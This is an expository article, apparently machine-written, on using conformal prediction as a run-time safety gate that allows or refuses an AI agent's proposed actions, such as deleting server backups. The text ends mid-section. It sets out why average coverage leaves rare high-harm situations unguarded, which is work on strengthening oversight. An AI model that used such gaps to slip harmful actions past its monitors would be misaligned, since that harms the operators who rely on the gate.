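# Average coverage and situation-specific guarantees for individual proposed actions

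## What does conformal prediction promise, and what does a safety gate need?

A safety gate is a run-time check that allows or refuses each action an AI agent proposes, before the action takes effect. Suppose an agent that looks after a company's servers proposes to delete a directory of old backups. The gate receives the exact command and the state of the machines, and its decision has to be correct for that command on those machines.

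Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses any predictive model to produce a range of plausible outcomes and limits how often that range misses the truth. Vovk, Gammerman and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s on. It is attractive for a safety gate because it needs very few assumptions about the data, and hardly anyone can be confident in a model of everything an agent might affect. But its guarantee is an average over situations, while a gate is used to decide whether to allow a particular action in a particular situation.

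### The quantity a gate has to bound

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describe such a gate in terms that carry over to other methods. Write s for the state of the world and a for the proposed action. The situation is the pair x = (s, a). Harm is a yes-or-no event H, with H = 1 when the action violates the safety requirements. What matters to the gate is P(H = 1 | x), the probability of harm in that situation. For someone who knew how the world responds to actions, computing it would be routine. One sums over the possible next states s′:

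P(H = 1 | x) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · P(H = 1 | s′)

Nobody knows the first factor exactly, so the gate must use a harm bound, a number that P(H = 1 | x) does not exceed. An action passes if its harm bound is within a set limit. Bengio and colleagues put the check at run time because developers cannot test a system on every query-output pair beforehand.

The idea belongs to a wider programme, guaranteed-safe AI, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In this programme, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that the system meets the specification according to the world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for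 people to check. A level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, which means the true probability is no larger than the bound. A harm bound for one situation is a bound of this type for one action, and at run time the verifier compares it with the limit.

Such a certificate is only as reliable as the world model behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof of safety over m steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.001 and m = 100, this lower bound is about 90%. Good average predictions are not enough either. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, argues that predictive accuracy alone does not establish a world model's safety, because errors can enter at other stages, from observation to feedback, and lead to unsafe decisions. The programme is also still mostly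 a plan. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents world models that are both learned and formally checkable as a vision for the next generation of agents.

Bengio and colleagues derive a harm bound from a Bayesian posterior. Conformal prediction is another way to get one, and it requires much less of the model.

### Nineteen calibration cases

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, keeps the data for fitting the model apart from the data for calibrating it. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a short recipe. Here it is for a gate, with α as the allowed rate of misses:

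1. Fit a model on one part of the data. For the gate, the model returns p̂(x), an estimate of the probability of harm.
2. Choose a conformity score S(x, y), a number that is larger the worse outcome y fits the model's prediction. A natural choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to y. "No harm" then scores p̂(x), and "harm" scores 1 − p̂(x).
3. Take n calibration cases that played no part in the fitting, and score each one with the outcome that actually occurred. The threshold q̂ is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of these scores, where the brackets mean rounding up.
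4. For a new situation x, form the prediction set C(x) = {y : S(x, y) ≤ q̂}, which holds every outcome that fits well enough.

This example uses invented scores for 19 past commands with known outcomes. In ascending order, the scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.38 and 0.85. The last score comes from a command that did harm although the model had estimated a 0.15 probability of harm. The other 18 commands did no harm. Three choices of α give the following prediction sets for new commands with estimated harm probabilities of 0.07, 0.30 and 0.50.

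| α | Rank | q̂ | C(x) if p̂ = 0.07 | C(x) if p̂ = 0.30 | C(x) if p̂ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18th | 0.38 | no harm | no harm | empty |
| 0.05 | 19th | 0.85 | no harm | both outcomes | both outcomes |
| 0.01 | 20th | +∞ | both outcomes | both outcomes | both outcomes |

A gate built on these sets would allow a command when C(x) contains only "no harm". Otherwise it would refuse the command, including when C(x) is empty because neither outcome fits well enough.

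The bottom row has too few calibration cases for α = 0.01. The threshold would be the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which doesn't exist, so by convention it is infinite and every set contains every outcome. A finite threshold needs (1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, or n ≥ 1/α − 1, which means at least 19 cases for α = 0.05 and 99 for α = 0.01. A gate meant to keep the risk of a disaster under one in a million would need at least 999,999 calibration cases with known outcomes before it could allow any action.

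### Why the average comes out right

The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that any reordering of them has the same joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Because the model was fixed before calibration, the scores are exchangeable too.

If there are no ties, the new command's score, computed with its true outcome, is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks when placed among the 19 old scores. It lies at or below the 18th smallest calibration score exactly when it is one of the 18 smallest of all 20, which has probability 18/20, or 90%. In general, the coverage is k/(n + 1), where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this coverage lies between 1 − α and 1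 − α + 1/(n + 1), and that the lower bound still holds when there are ties.

The argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. A poor model makes the sets less informative, but they still cover at the promised rate. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even scores of random noise give valid coverage, because the sets are then random selections of outcomes, large enough to include the true one at that rate. The argument doesn't depend on the situation x either, since it uses only the rank of one number among 20, whichever command produced it.

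Exchangeability may not hold for a safety gate. Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume that the input distribution will shift, because using powerful AI creates unprecedented situations. An agent that picks its own actions can also violate exchangeability.

### Which draws the probability covers

A statement such as "95% coverage" is incomplete until one says what varies. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, separate two readings. Write Y for the outcome (for the gate, whether harm occurs) and let the new case have index n + 1. Marginal coverage is

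P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α,

with the probability taken over the calibration data, the new situation and its outcome together. Conditional coverage is

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | Xₙ₊₁ = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x,

where "almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. Here the situation stays fixed, while the outcome and the calibration data vary.

Barber and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doctor who gives each patient a range for the expected drop in blood pressure. Under marginal coverage at 95%, the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%. Conditional coverage rules that out, but no method can guarantee it for every data distribution without giving uninformative sets where situations vary continuously.

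Both definitions still average over calibration sets, which fits practice badly because a company calibrates its gate once and then runs it for months. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, raise the same problem for clinical use, where nobody will collect a fresh calibration set for every round of patients. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images of colon tissue, calibrated it on many small separate sets, and measured the coverage each one gave. With a 90% target and ten cases per set, average coverage met the target, but 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%. With 200 cases per set, this shortfall disappeared.

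What one wants for a single calibration is calibration-conditional coverage. With D for the calibration data and δ for the chance of an unlucky draw, it reads

P_D( P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | D) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over new situations and outcomes with D fixed, and the outer one is over the draw of D. For independent draws without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the inner probability follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With ten cases and α = 0.1, the chance of coverage below 85% is therefore 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so the tissue result doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the images. For the 19 commands at α = 0.1, coverage averages 90%, but it has a 42% chance of being below 90% and an 8% chance of being below 80%.

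Running the method at a stricter level than the target fixes this, given enough data. For δ = 0.05 at a 90% target, 19 cases are too few but 29 are enough: with 19, even using the largest score as the threshold, coverage falls short with probability 0.9¹⁹, about 13.5%. Ordinary split conformal prediction needs roughly 2,500 cases to keep coverage from falling more than one percentage point below 90%, again with δ = 0.05. Kladny and colleagues object that medicine rarely has calibration sets large enough for such tight guarantees. An agent that logs every command may provide more calibration data, if someone can establish afterwards which commands did harm.

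The Beta result needs independent draws, while marginal coverage needs only exchangeability. It also depends on splitting the data, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to full conformal prediction. That method refits the model for each candidate outcome and uses all the data for both fitting and calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which its coverage drops to zero on a fraction of training sets close to α. They call that score highly degenerate, and ordinary scores may behave well.

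| Guarantee | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | nothing | calibration data, situation, outcome |
| Calibration-conditional | calibration data | situation, outcome |
| Conditional | situation | calibration data, outcome |
| Conditional, with calibration data fixed | calibration data, situation | outcome |

### From a prediction set to a harm bound

When the gate rules on the backup command, calibration is over and the situation is known. Only the outcome is open, which is the bottom row of the table. Suppose coverage holds in that sense at x,

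P(Y ∈ C(x) | X = x, D) ≥ 1 − α,

and suppose the set comes out as C(x) = {no harm}. The outcome then lies outside the set exactly when harm occurs, so

P(H = 1 | x) = P(Y ∉ C(x) | X = x, D) ≤ α.

The equality assumes that the calibration cases add no information about the new outcome once x is known, as with independent draws. Under that assumption, the prediction set gives a harm bound of α, which a verifier can compare with the limit.

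The step fails if the calibration data are not held fixed. Suppose a command is certain to do harm in situation x, and a method's prediction set at x is {harm} for 95% of the calibration sets that could be drawn and {no harm} for the rest. Conditional coverage at x is 95%, as required at α = 0.05. But a company whose calibration set gives {no harm} has a gate that clears the harmful command every time x comes up. Conditional coverage averaged over calibration sets guarantees only that the probability that the gate clears x, multiplied by the probability that x does harm, is at most α.

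Marginal coverage gives no bound on coverage in a particular situation x. Holding the calibration data fixed doesn't help, because coverage is still averaged over situations. In the example with 19 scores, the gate at α = 0.1 clears a command that has a 30% chance of harm according to its own model. If that estimate is correct, coverage for that command is 70%, and higher coverage for other commands keeps the average at 90% or above.

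The smallest α at which "harm" drops out of the set is the conformal p-value, (1 + k)/(n + 1), where k is the number of calibration scores at least as large as the score of "harm". For the command with p̂ = 0.30, it is 2/20, or 10%. This reflects how the score ranks among those of past commands, not the probability of harm, so it doesn't help a safety gate either. The true chance of harm from that command could be 100% and the marginal guarantee would still hold. When situations vary continuously, any single x has probability zero, so what happens at that x alone doesn't affect the average.

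## Why does average coverage not clear a particular action?

Marginal coverage limits how many prediction sets miss the true outcome, but not which situations the misses fall in. Suppose the gate on the company's servers rules on 10,000 commands, and its prediction set is {no harm} every time, so it allows them all. Of these commands, 9,900 are routine, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing harm. The other 100 are unusual, for example deletions on machines halfway through a migration, and each has a 90% chance of doing harm. Every harmful command is a miss, so the expected number of misses is

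9,900 × 0.001 + 100 × 0.9 = 9.9 + 90 = 99.9.

Overall coverage is 99%, but it is 99.9% for the routine commands and 10% for the unusual ones. When the gate allows an unusual command, such as a deletion during a migration, an engineer who takes the overall miss rate of 1% as the risk underestimates it by a factor of 90, because the miss rate for unusual commands is 90%.

A gate could reach the same 99% without reading the commands. Harmful commands are so rare that answering "no harm" every time is right often enough, although it misses every harmful one. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes how calibration can produce this result. When one outcome is rare, scores from the common outcome dominate the calibration data and determine the threshold, so coverage of the rare outcome can drop to nearly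 zero while overall coverage holds.

More calibration data would pin down the overall coverage rate more precisely, but the misses would still fall in the same situations. Cotton (2026) makes a related point in *Marginally Useful* about the common practice of pooling forecast errors from all situations. Pooling secures the average guarantee but worsens the logarithmic score, a standard measure of forecast quality, and no amount of further data reduces this effect.

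### What the misses cost

Suppose a harmful routine command causes $100 of damage, while a harmful unusual one causes $1,000,000 because it destroys the only copy of something. The same 99.9 expected misses can then have very different consequences, depending on which kind of command they involve.

| Where the misses fall | Routine misses | Unusual misses | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
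| Only on routine commands | 99.9 | 0 | $9,990 |
| Evenly on all commands | 98.9 | 1.0 | about $1.01 million |
| As in the example | 9.9 | 90 | about $90 million |

Coverage is 99% in every row, while the expected cost varies by a factor of about 9,000. Marginal coverage does limit the average cost. If no miss costs more than L, the average cost per command is at most αL, which is $10,000 here. The bottom row is within that limit, at about $9,000 per command, even though each unusual command has an expected cost of $900,000.

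In *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, Wang and Dobriban (2026) derive the highest expected loss an action can have if the set covers the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α. It equals the worst loss inside the set, plus α times the amount by which the worst loss outside the set exceeds it. Allowing a command with the set {no harm} can therefore cost up to αL in expectation, where L is the loss if harm occurs. If refusing costs a fixed amount r in delay, their rule allows the command only when αL is below r. With r = $50 and L = $1,000,000, α has to be below 0.00005, far less than the 0.01 of a 99% set.

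Even this calculation assumes that coverage holds in the situation at hand. Wang and Dobriban derive the rule under that assumption, then apply it to sets with marginal coverage. They report fewer critical mistakes than with competing methods in medical diagnosis and safety-critical tasks. These results are good evidence for the rule, but they don't give a bound for a single command. In the example, the expected loss from an unusual command is 90 times what the formula gives at α = 0.01.

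### How many situations can have poor coverage

Average coverage does limit how common poor coverage can be. Colombo (2026) shows in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* that if marginal (average) coverage is 1 − α, at least a share 1 − η of situations, weighted by their probability, have coverage of at least 1 − α/η.

The proof needs only Markov's inequality: if a quantity is never negative, the share of cases in which it reaches a is at most its mean divided by a. Otherwise those cases alone would push the mean above its actual value. Marginal coverage means that m(X) has a mean of at most α. Setting a = α/η gives

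P( m(X) ≥ α/η ) ≤ α / (α/η) = η.

So the miss rate is below α/η in at least a fraction 1 − η of situations. Barber and colleagues had already proved the same inequality for groups in 2020. If a method has marginal coverage 1 − αη, its coverage is at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a fraction η of situations.

With α = 0.001 and η = 0.1, coverage is at least 99% in at least 90% of situations. With α = 0.01 and η = 0.01, the bound on coverage is 1 − 1 = 0, so it guarantees nothing. A method can have 99% marginal coverage and still miss every time in 1% of situations, if it never misses elsewhere. In the server example, 1% of situations have a miss rate of 90% or more, close to the maximum of 1.11% possible at its overall miss rate.

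Stronger guarantees from this bound quickly require many more calibration cases. To have 99% coverage in 99.9% of situations, a company would need α = 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, and so at least 99,999 calibration cases. It still wouldn't know which situations make up the remaining 0.1%.

Colombo's first bound also averages over calibration sets. For a single set, one can apply Markov's inequality to that set's own miss rate. With 10,000 independent calibration cases and α = 0.001, under the Beta distribution from the previous section, the overall miss rate is below about 0.23% with probability 99.9%. When it is, coverage is at least 97.7% in at least 90% of situations.

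Cantelli's inequality gives a second bound, which uses the variance V of conditional coverage across situations. For α below one half, at least a share 1 − η of situations have coverage of at least

1 − α − √( V(1 − η)/η ).

V is usually unknown. Colombo shows that it can't exceed α(1 − α), and substituting that value gives a version of Cantelli's bound that needs no assumptions. Markov's bound is higher than this version when η is greater than α, and otherwise neither bound is above zero. Cantelli's inequality therefore helps only if someone can show that V is small.

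### An attempt to measure the variance

Colombo estimated V on four datasets, using ordinary split conformal prediction and three methods that adapt more closely to the situation. The target coverage was 95%. Each figure below is a mean over ten random splits of the data, and the ranges span the four methods.

| Dataset | Marginal coverage | Estimated V |
|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 93.9–95.8% | 0.007–0.010 |
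| Airfoil Self-Noise | 94.1–95.3% | 0.012–0.015 |
| Forest Cover Type | 93.8–94.8% | 0.008–0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 93.0–94.9% | 0.007–0.008 |

Variances as small as these still allow very low coverage in some situations. The server example has a variance of 0.0080, and 1% of its situations have 10% coverage. If V = 0.008 is accurate and α = 0.05, Cantelli's bound gives at least 68% coverage in 90% of situations, where Markov's gives 50%. For 99% of situations, Cantelli's bound gives only 6%.

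The estimates may also be unreliable. Colombo estimated coverage at each point as the share of its nearest neighbours whose prediction sets contained the true outcome. The number of neighbours was the logarithm of the sample size, rounded down, which is five for samples of about 150 to 400. If coverage were exactly 95% everywhere, V would be zero, but chance variation among five neighbours would still produce an estimate of about 0.95 × 0.05 / 5 = 0.0095. That is as large as most of the reported figures, so for samples of that size they don't distinguish uneven coverage from noise. Larger samples use more neighbours, which reduces the noise.

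Colombo's theorem allows for estimation error, but the plotted bounds assume none. An error of five percentage points in each estimate is enough to push the bound for 90% of situations below zero. With five neighbours, each estimate must be a multiple of 20%, so where the true coverage is 95%, the error is always at least five points. The experiment shows that V is easy to compute and may be useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't establish good coverage in nearly all situations on any of the four datasets.

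### Reading the average as a personal risk

Medical papers often present conformal sets as if the coverage rate applied to the individual patient. Jessica Hullman lists this first among the misconceptions in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*. Her example is a *Nature Medicine* commentary that starts from the idea that each patient is unique and offers conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty".

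Some papers still make this mistake. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, correctly calls the guarantee marginal but in the next sentence claims an uncertainty bound for each individual. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, on lung cancer, argues that a clinical model must convey how far to trust its prediction for the individual patient, and that conformal prediction does this.

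The 95% describes the procedure over many patients. It's easy to mistakenly apply it to a single patient's set because the set does depend on the patient. Two patients with different scans can get different sets, and a larger set often indicates a harder case. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares this mistake to the familiar misreading of a 95% confidence interval, in which people apply the long-run rate to the one interval in front of them.

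Mistaking average coverage for a guarantee about each command is most harmful when a set contains a single outcome, because the gate allows a command if its set is {no harm}. Suppose that α = 0.05 and that 800 of 1,000 commands get a set with both outcomes, which always includes the true outcome. The 50 permitted misses could then all fall on the other 200 commands, whose set is {no harm}. A quarter of the commands that the gate allows would do harm, even though average coverage is 95%.

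### When an average is good enough

An average is enough for many decisions. For example, suppose the company can undo any of 10,000 commands for $100 each, and the miss rate is 1%. If the misses are independent, there will be about 100 of them, and rarely more than 120. The company can budget $12,000 and does not need to know which commands went wrong. A reader of Hullman's list who predicts health insurance claims reported very good coverage over long periods, even through Covid, but doubted that coverage over a population should persuade any one patient to have an invasive test.

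The chance to correct mistakes also matters. In *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024), Hullman discusses the machine learning researcher Ben Recht's argument that it hardly matters whether prediction bands were right when a decision-maker has several opportunities to correct course. Recht meant this as a reason to do without the bands, but it equally supports tolerating bands that are right only on average. The statistician Andrew Gelman replied that it depends on the decision. Expected values are enough for a long run of low-stakes decisions, where utility is roughly linear, but uncertainty matters much more in one big decision with little room to adapt.

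*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) describes a formal result in favour of averages. For decision-makers who want the best level of utility they can count on with high probability, well-designed sets with marginal coverage do as well as optimising the decision directly. The result depends heavily on that goal. All three rows of the cost table have misses in just under 1% of commands, so someone who considers only the other 99% would rate them equally. But the difference between $9,990 and $90 million is most of what matters for a safety gate.

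### Every probability needs a description of the case

A more fundamental way to defend averages is to question whether a single case has a probability of its own. John Venn's example, recounted in *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), is the chance that John Smith, aged 50, will die at 61. Smith belongs to many groups, each with its own death rate. This is the reference class problem. Frequentists such as Venn and Hans Reichenbach originally raised it against single-case probabilities, but Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that it affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions. He proposes treating all probability as conditional, and concedes that this leaves open which condition to use.

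On this view, conditional coverage at x is also an average, taken over all cases that share the description x. Marginal coverage uses a coarser description, such as "a command like those in the log". *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) gives a practical argument for coarse descriptions, since we can learn the average outcome in a large class from data, but never an individual's probability. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, because one can choose a prediction method with a calibration guarantee on the sets of interest.

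That advice is reasonable, but here it counts against relying on marginal coverage. When a gate evaluates a deletion during a migration, the relevant set is narrower than "all commands". The gate has information about the migration, and the chance of harm is 90% when that fact is taken into account and 1% when it is ignored. Ignoring a known fact that changes the risk so much is a mistake, even if there is no "true" probability that is independent of the facts considered.

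Narrow classes often have little data, which is a reason to use a broader one. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* quotes Reichenbach's rule, which was to use the narrowest class for which suitable statistics exist. If the log contains 30 comparable deletions and none did harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate is still 9.5%. The log probably contains no earlier case of the exact command and machine state, so any method has to use information from other cases, and that use needs a justification.

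### The backup deletion

The defence of averages fails for the proposed deletion of old backups, because if the directory holds the only copy of a customer database, the company cannot correct the mistake afterwards. Another reader of Hullman's blog argued similarly that after a wrong medical diagnosis there will be further decisions, but the options are usually worse than at the start.

Errors on rare commands are hard to detect as well as hard to estimate. The 100 unusual commands in the example may each be of a different kind. There would then be only one result for each kind, and a monitor that tracks overall coverage would show 99% and raise no alarm. An agent that chooses its own actions may also reach such commands more often than they occur in the calibration data.

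The size of a loss also matters, because good results on routine commands can't make up for a large enough one. In the example, the unusual commands account for more than 99.99% of the expected cost. If a single loss would put the company out of business, there would be no later decisions to bring its results back in line with the average.

A company could reasonably use a marginal guarantee for commands that it can easily undo. But before it lets an agent delete what may be the last copy of a database, it needs a bound on harm that holds for that situation, or at least for a group of situations that excludes the thousands of harmless routine commands.

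## Why can no method guarantee coverage in every situation without assumptions?

A company that wants a bound on harm for one particular deletion needs conditional coverage. Ideally, that coverage would hold for every possible data distribution, as marginal coverage does. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution. If a situation has never occurred in the calibration data, the data can't rule out that it is an exception to the patterns seen so far.

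### The theorem

Angelopoulos and colleagues give the result in the following form. Call a situation together with its outcome a case, and let Q be the distribution that cases come from. Suppose a method builds its prediction sets from n independent calibration cases and has conditional coverage of at least 1 − α for every possible Q. Then for every Q in which no single situation has positive probability,

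P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α for every situation x and every outcome y.

The probability is over the calibration data and any random choices the method makes. The bound applies even when the outcome y is implausible. For example, if x is a command that only lists the files in a folder, the prediction set must still include "harm" with probability at least 1 − α.

A method that ignores the data can achieve coverage of exactly 1 − α in every situation. With probability 1 − α it returns the set of all outcomes, and otherwise it returns the empty set.

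A method that is valid for awkward distributions must give large sets even when the distribution is simple, because the theorem's conclusion holds for every Q without repeated situations. We can never tell from the data that the distribution isn't awkward, so the method always has to allow for the possibility that it is.

### The proof

The proof compares Q with an almost identical distribution. Let x be a situation, such as the deletion of the backup directory, let y be an outcome, such as "harm", and let ε be a small number.

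1. Let Q′ be the distribution that produces a case from Q with probability 1 − ε, and the pair (x, y) with probability ε.
2. Under Q, the situation x has probability zero, so conditional coverage requires nothing there. Under Q′ it has positive probability, so the method must cover the outcome at x. That outcome is always y, because Q itself has no chance of producing x. Under Q′, therefore, C(x) includes y with probability at least 1 − α.
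3. The n calibration cases from Q′ include the added pair with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most nε. If they don't include it, they are distributed exactly like n cases from Q. So under Q, C(x) includes y with probability at least 1 − α − nε.
4. The probability under Q doesn't depend on ε, and step 3 holds for every ε above zero. Letting ε go to zero gives the theorem.

With 10,000 calibration cases and ε equal to one in a billion, nε is 0.00001, so the data would almost never reveal the change. Collecting more data doesn't help, because for any n one can choose a smaller ε.

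A gate has to handle situations much like those in the altered distribution, where isolated exceptions are scattered among similar situations. For example, deleting a directory of old backups can be harmless on a thousand machines but disastrous on the one where the directory holds the only copy of a database. The distribution may still look contrived, since few people expect such exceptions. Someone who finds them implausible has a reason to adopt an assumption that excludes them, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

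The theorem limits only what a method can guarantee. A conformal method with a good model may have close to 95% coverage in every situation under the distribution the company actually faces, but it can't guarantee this for every distribution and still give useful sets.

### What a gate could still allow

A gate can allow an action only if "harm" is missing from C(x). The theorem, applied with y = "harm", shows that the gate allows any given action with probability at most α. For α = 0.01, that is at most 1%, even if no command ever does harm and the log contains a billion harmless commands. The gate can use the data to decide which actions get this 1% chance, but not to raise any action's chance above 1%.

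Conditional coverage here still averages over calibration sets, but bounding harm requires coverage with the calibration data held fixed. Suppose a method guarantees coverage at x for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. Under Q′ the outcome at x is always "harm", so for each calibration set, C(x) either always covers the outcome or never does. C(x) must therefore include "harm" for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets. By the same four steps, the gate allows any given action with probability at most δ.

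For outcomes that can be any real number, such as the change in a company's revenue, the prediction set C(x) has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. In any interval of length a + b, each point is missing from C(x) with probability at most α, so the expected missing length is at most α(a + b). If C(x) has length a or less, at least b of the interval is missing, and by Markov's inequality this has probability at most α(a + b)/b. This bound falls to α as b grows, for any a, so C(x) has finite length with probability at most α. Its expected length is therefore infinite.

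### The same result as a hypothesis test

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, derive the impossibility from classical statistics. They treat a prediction set as the result of a series of tests, one for each candidate outcome y. Each test adds the pair (x, y) to the calibration data and checks whether the enlarged data are consistent with the assumptions. The prediction set contains every y that isn't rejected. Coverage of 1 − α means the test wrongly rejects the true outcome with probability at most α.

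The size of the prediction set depends on the test's power, or how often it rejects when it should. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and someone picks the outcome at x uniformly at random. A small prediction set would exclude most of these picks, so the test would have to reject them often.

But a method with conditional coverage for every distribution must also be valid for one that matches Q everywhere except at x, where all outcomes are equally likely. Since x has probability zero, this change does not affect the calibration data. Under the altered distribution, the random pick is the true outcome, so the test may reject it with probability at most α. The prediction set therefore contains, on average, at least a fraction 1 − α of all outcomes. For a gate with α = 0.05, the set contains at least 1.9 of the two outcomes on average.

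Tibshirani and colleagues present the impossibility as well known and contribute a shorter proof that explains it. The proof uses a theorem that Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Le Cam. By this theorem, a test's power is at most α plus the distance between the distributions it must accept and those it should reject. Here the distance is zero, because conditional coverage requires the test to accept the same distribution it would have to reject.

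They use the same approach to show that any method with marginal coverage for all exchangeable distributions is a form of conformal prediction with some score. So a company can't avoid the problem by using another type of method that works under equally weak assumptions.

### Coverage in every sufficiently large group

If coverage in every situation is too much to ask, one could ask for it in every group of situations that isn't too rare. Barber and colleagues studied this version. It requires

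P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | Xₙ₊₁ ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α

for every distribution and every group G that has probability at least η. With η = 1 this is marginal coverage, and as η goes to zero it becomes conditional coverage. With η = 0.001, it would protect any kind of command that makes up at least one in a thousand, without anyone having to say in advance which kinds matter.

The easy way to get this guarantee is the one already described, an ordinary conformal method with a miss rate of αη instead of α. For any group G with probability at least η,

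αη ≥ P(miss) ≥ P(miss and X ∈ G) = P(X ∈ G) · P(miss | X ∈ G) ≥ η · P(miss | X ∈ G).

Dividing by η gives a miss rate of at most α in the group. For α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the method needs 99.5% marginal coverage, which requires at least 199 calibration cases. For α = 0.01 and η = 0.001, it needs 99.999%, which requires at least 99,999 cases, as in the earlier example. With exactly that many, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so a single surprising command determines it.

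This is a crude solution, because it makes the sets larger everywhere instead of finding the groups where the model does badly. Barber and colleagues prove that essentially nothing does better. Let L(1 − t) be the shortest average length that someone who knew Q could achieve with marginal coverage 1 − t. If outcomes are real numbers and no single situation has positive probability, any method with the group guarantee has an expected length of at least

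the minimum over c between 0 and 1 of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L(1 − cαη).

Setting c = 1 gives L(1 − αη), the best possible length for the easy solution. A smaller c means running the method at an even stricter level and sometimes returning the empty set, which occasionally saves a little length.

For example, suppose the outcome is some function of the situation plus standard normal noise. The minimum is then at c = 1 for both pairs of α and η.

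| α | η | Marginal coverage needed | Fewest calibration cases | Length if Q is known | Least expected length for any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 99.5% | 199 | 3.92 | 5.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 99.999% | 99,999 | 5.15 | 8.83 |

Someone who knew Q could use the lengths in the fifth column and have coverage 1 − α in every situation. Without assumptions, even the weaker group guarantee requires intervals 43% longer in the first row and 71% longer in the second, no matter how much data there is.

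### Why large groups don't make it easy

Guaranteeing coverage for every group is difficult because this includes groups that nobody could identify beforehand, such as the commands that will turn out to do harm. Barber and colleagues show that a method with the group guarantee must also have coverage of at least 1 − α in every set of cases that has probability at least η, including sets defined by the cases' outcomes.

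Suppose a list contains M cases drawn from Q, where M is very large, and we draw the calibration cases and the new case at random from this list, with replacement. Drawing from the list defines a distribution, so the guarantee has to hold for it. No situation appears twice on the list, so the situations in which harm occurred form their own group. If that group is large enough, the method must cover "harm" there at the required rate. But n + 1 draws from the list are just like n + 1 draws from Q unless the same entry is drawn twice, which has probability at most n(n + 1)/(2M). Since M can be arbitrarily large, the same coverage must hold under Q.

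This has severe consequences in the server example, where 99% of commands are routine and each have a 0.1% chance of harm, while 1% are unusual and each have a 90% chance. Let α = 0.01 and η = 0.001, and suppose that no exact situation repeats. Routine commands that do harm make up 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 of all cases. Together with a few harmful unusual commands, they form a set of cases with probability 0.001. The method may miss at most 1% of this set, or 0.00001 of all cases.

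The gate has to decide before the outcome is known, and all routine commands are equally risky, so it allows harmful and harmless ones at the same rate. It can therefore allow at most 0.00001/0.00099, or about 1%, of routine commands. Each has a risk of harm that is a tenth of the 1% that α permits, so a gate designed with knowledge of Q could allow them all.

The group guarantee is practical when harm is much rarer than αη. Suppose instead that routine commands have a one-in-a-million chance of harm and that the model's estimates are correct. With 99,999 calibration cases, there is about a 90% chance that no routine command among them did harm. The largest calibration score then almost certainly comes from a harmless unusual command, and the standard method allows every routine command and refuses the unusual ones. So a company could use this guarantee for commands that almost never do harm,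 if it can collect that much data.

### Bounding the probability of harm directly

A gate could estimate the probability of harm, with a confidence interval, instead of predicting the outcome. This looks easier, because confidence intervals usually get narrower with more data, while a single outcome stays uncertain. A harm bound u(x) gives such an interval, from 0 to u(x).

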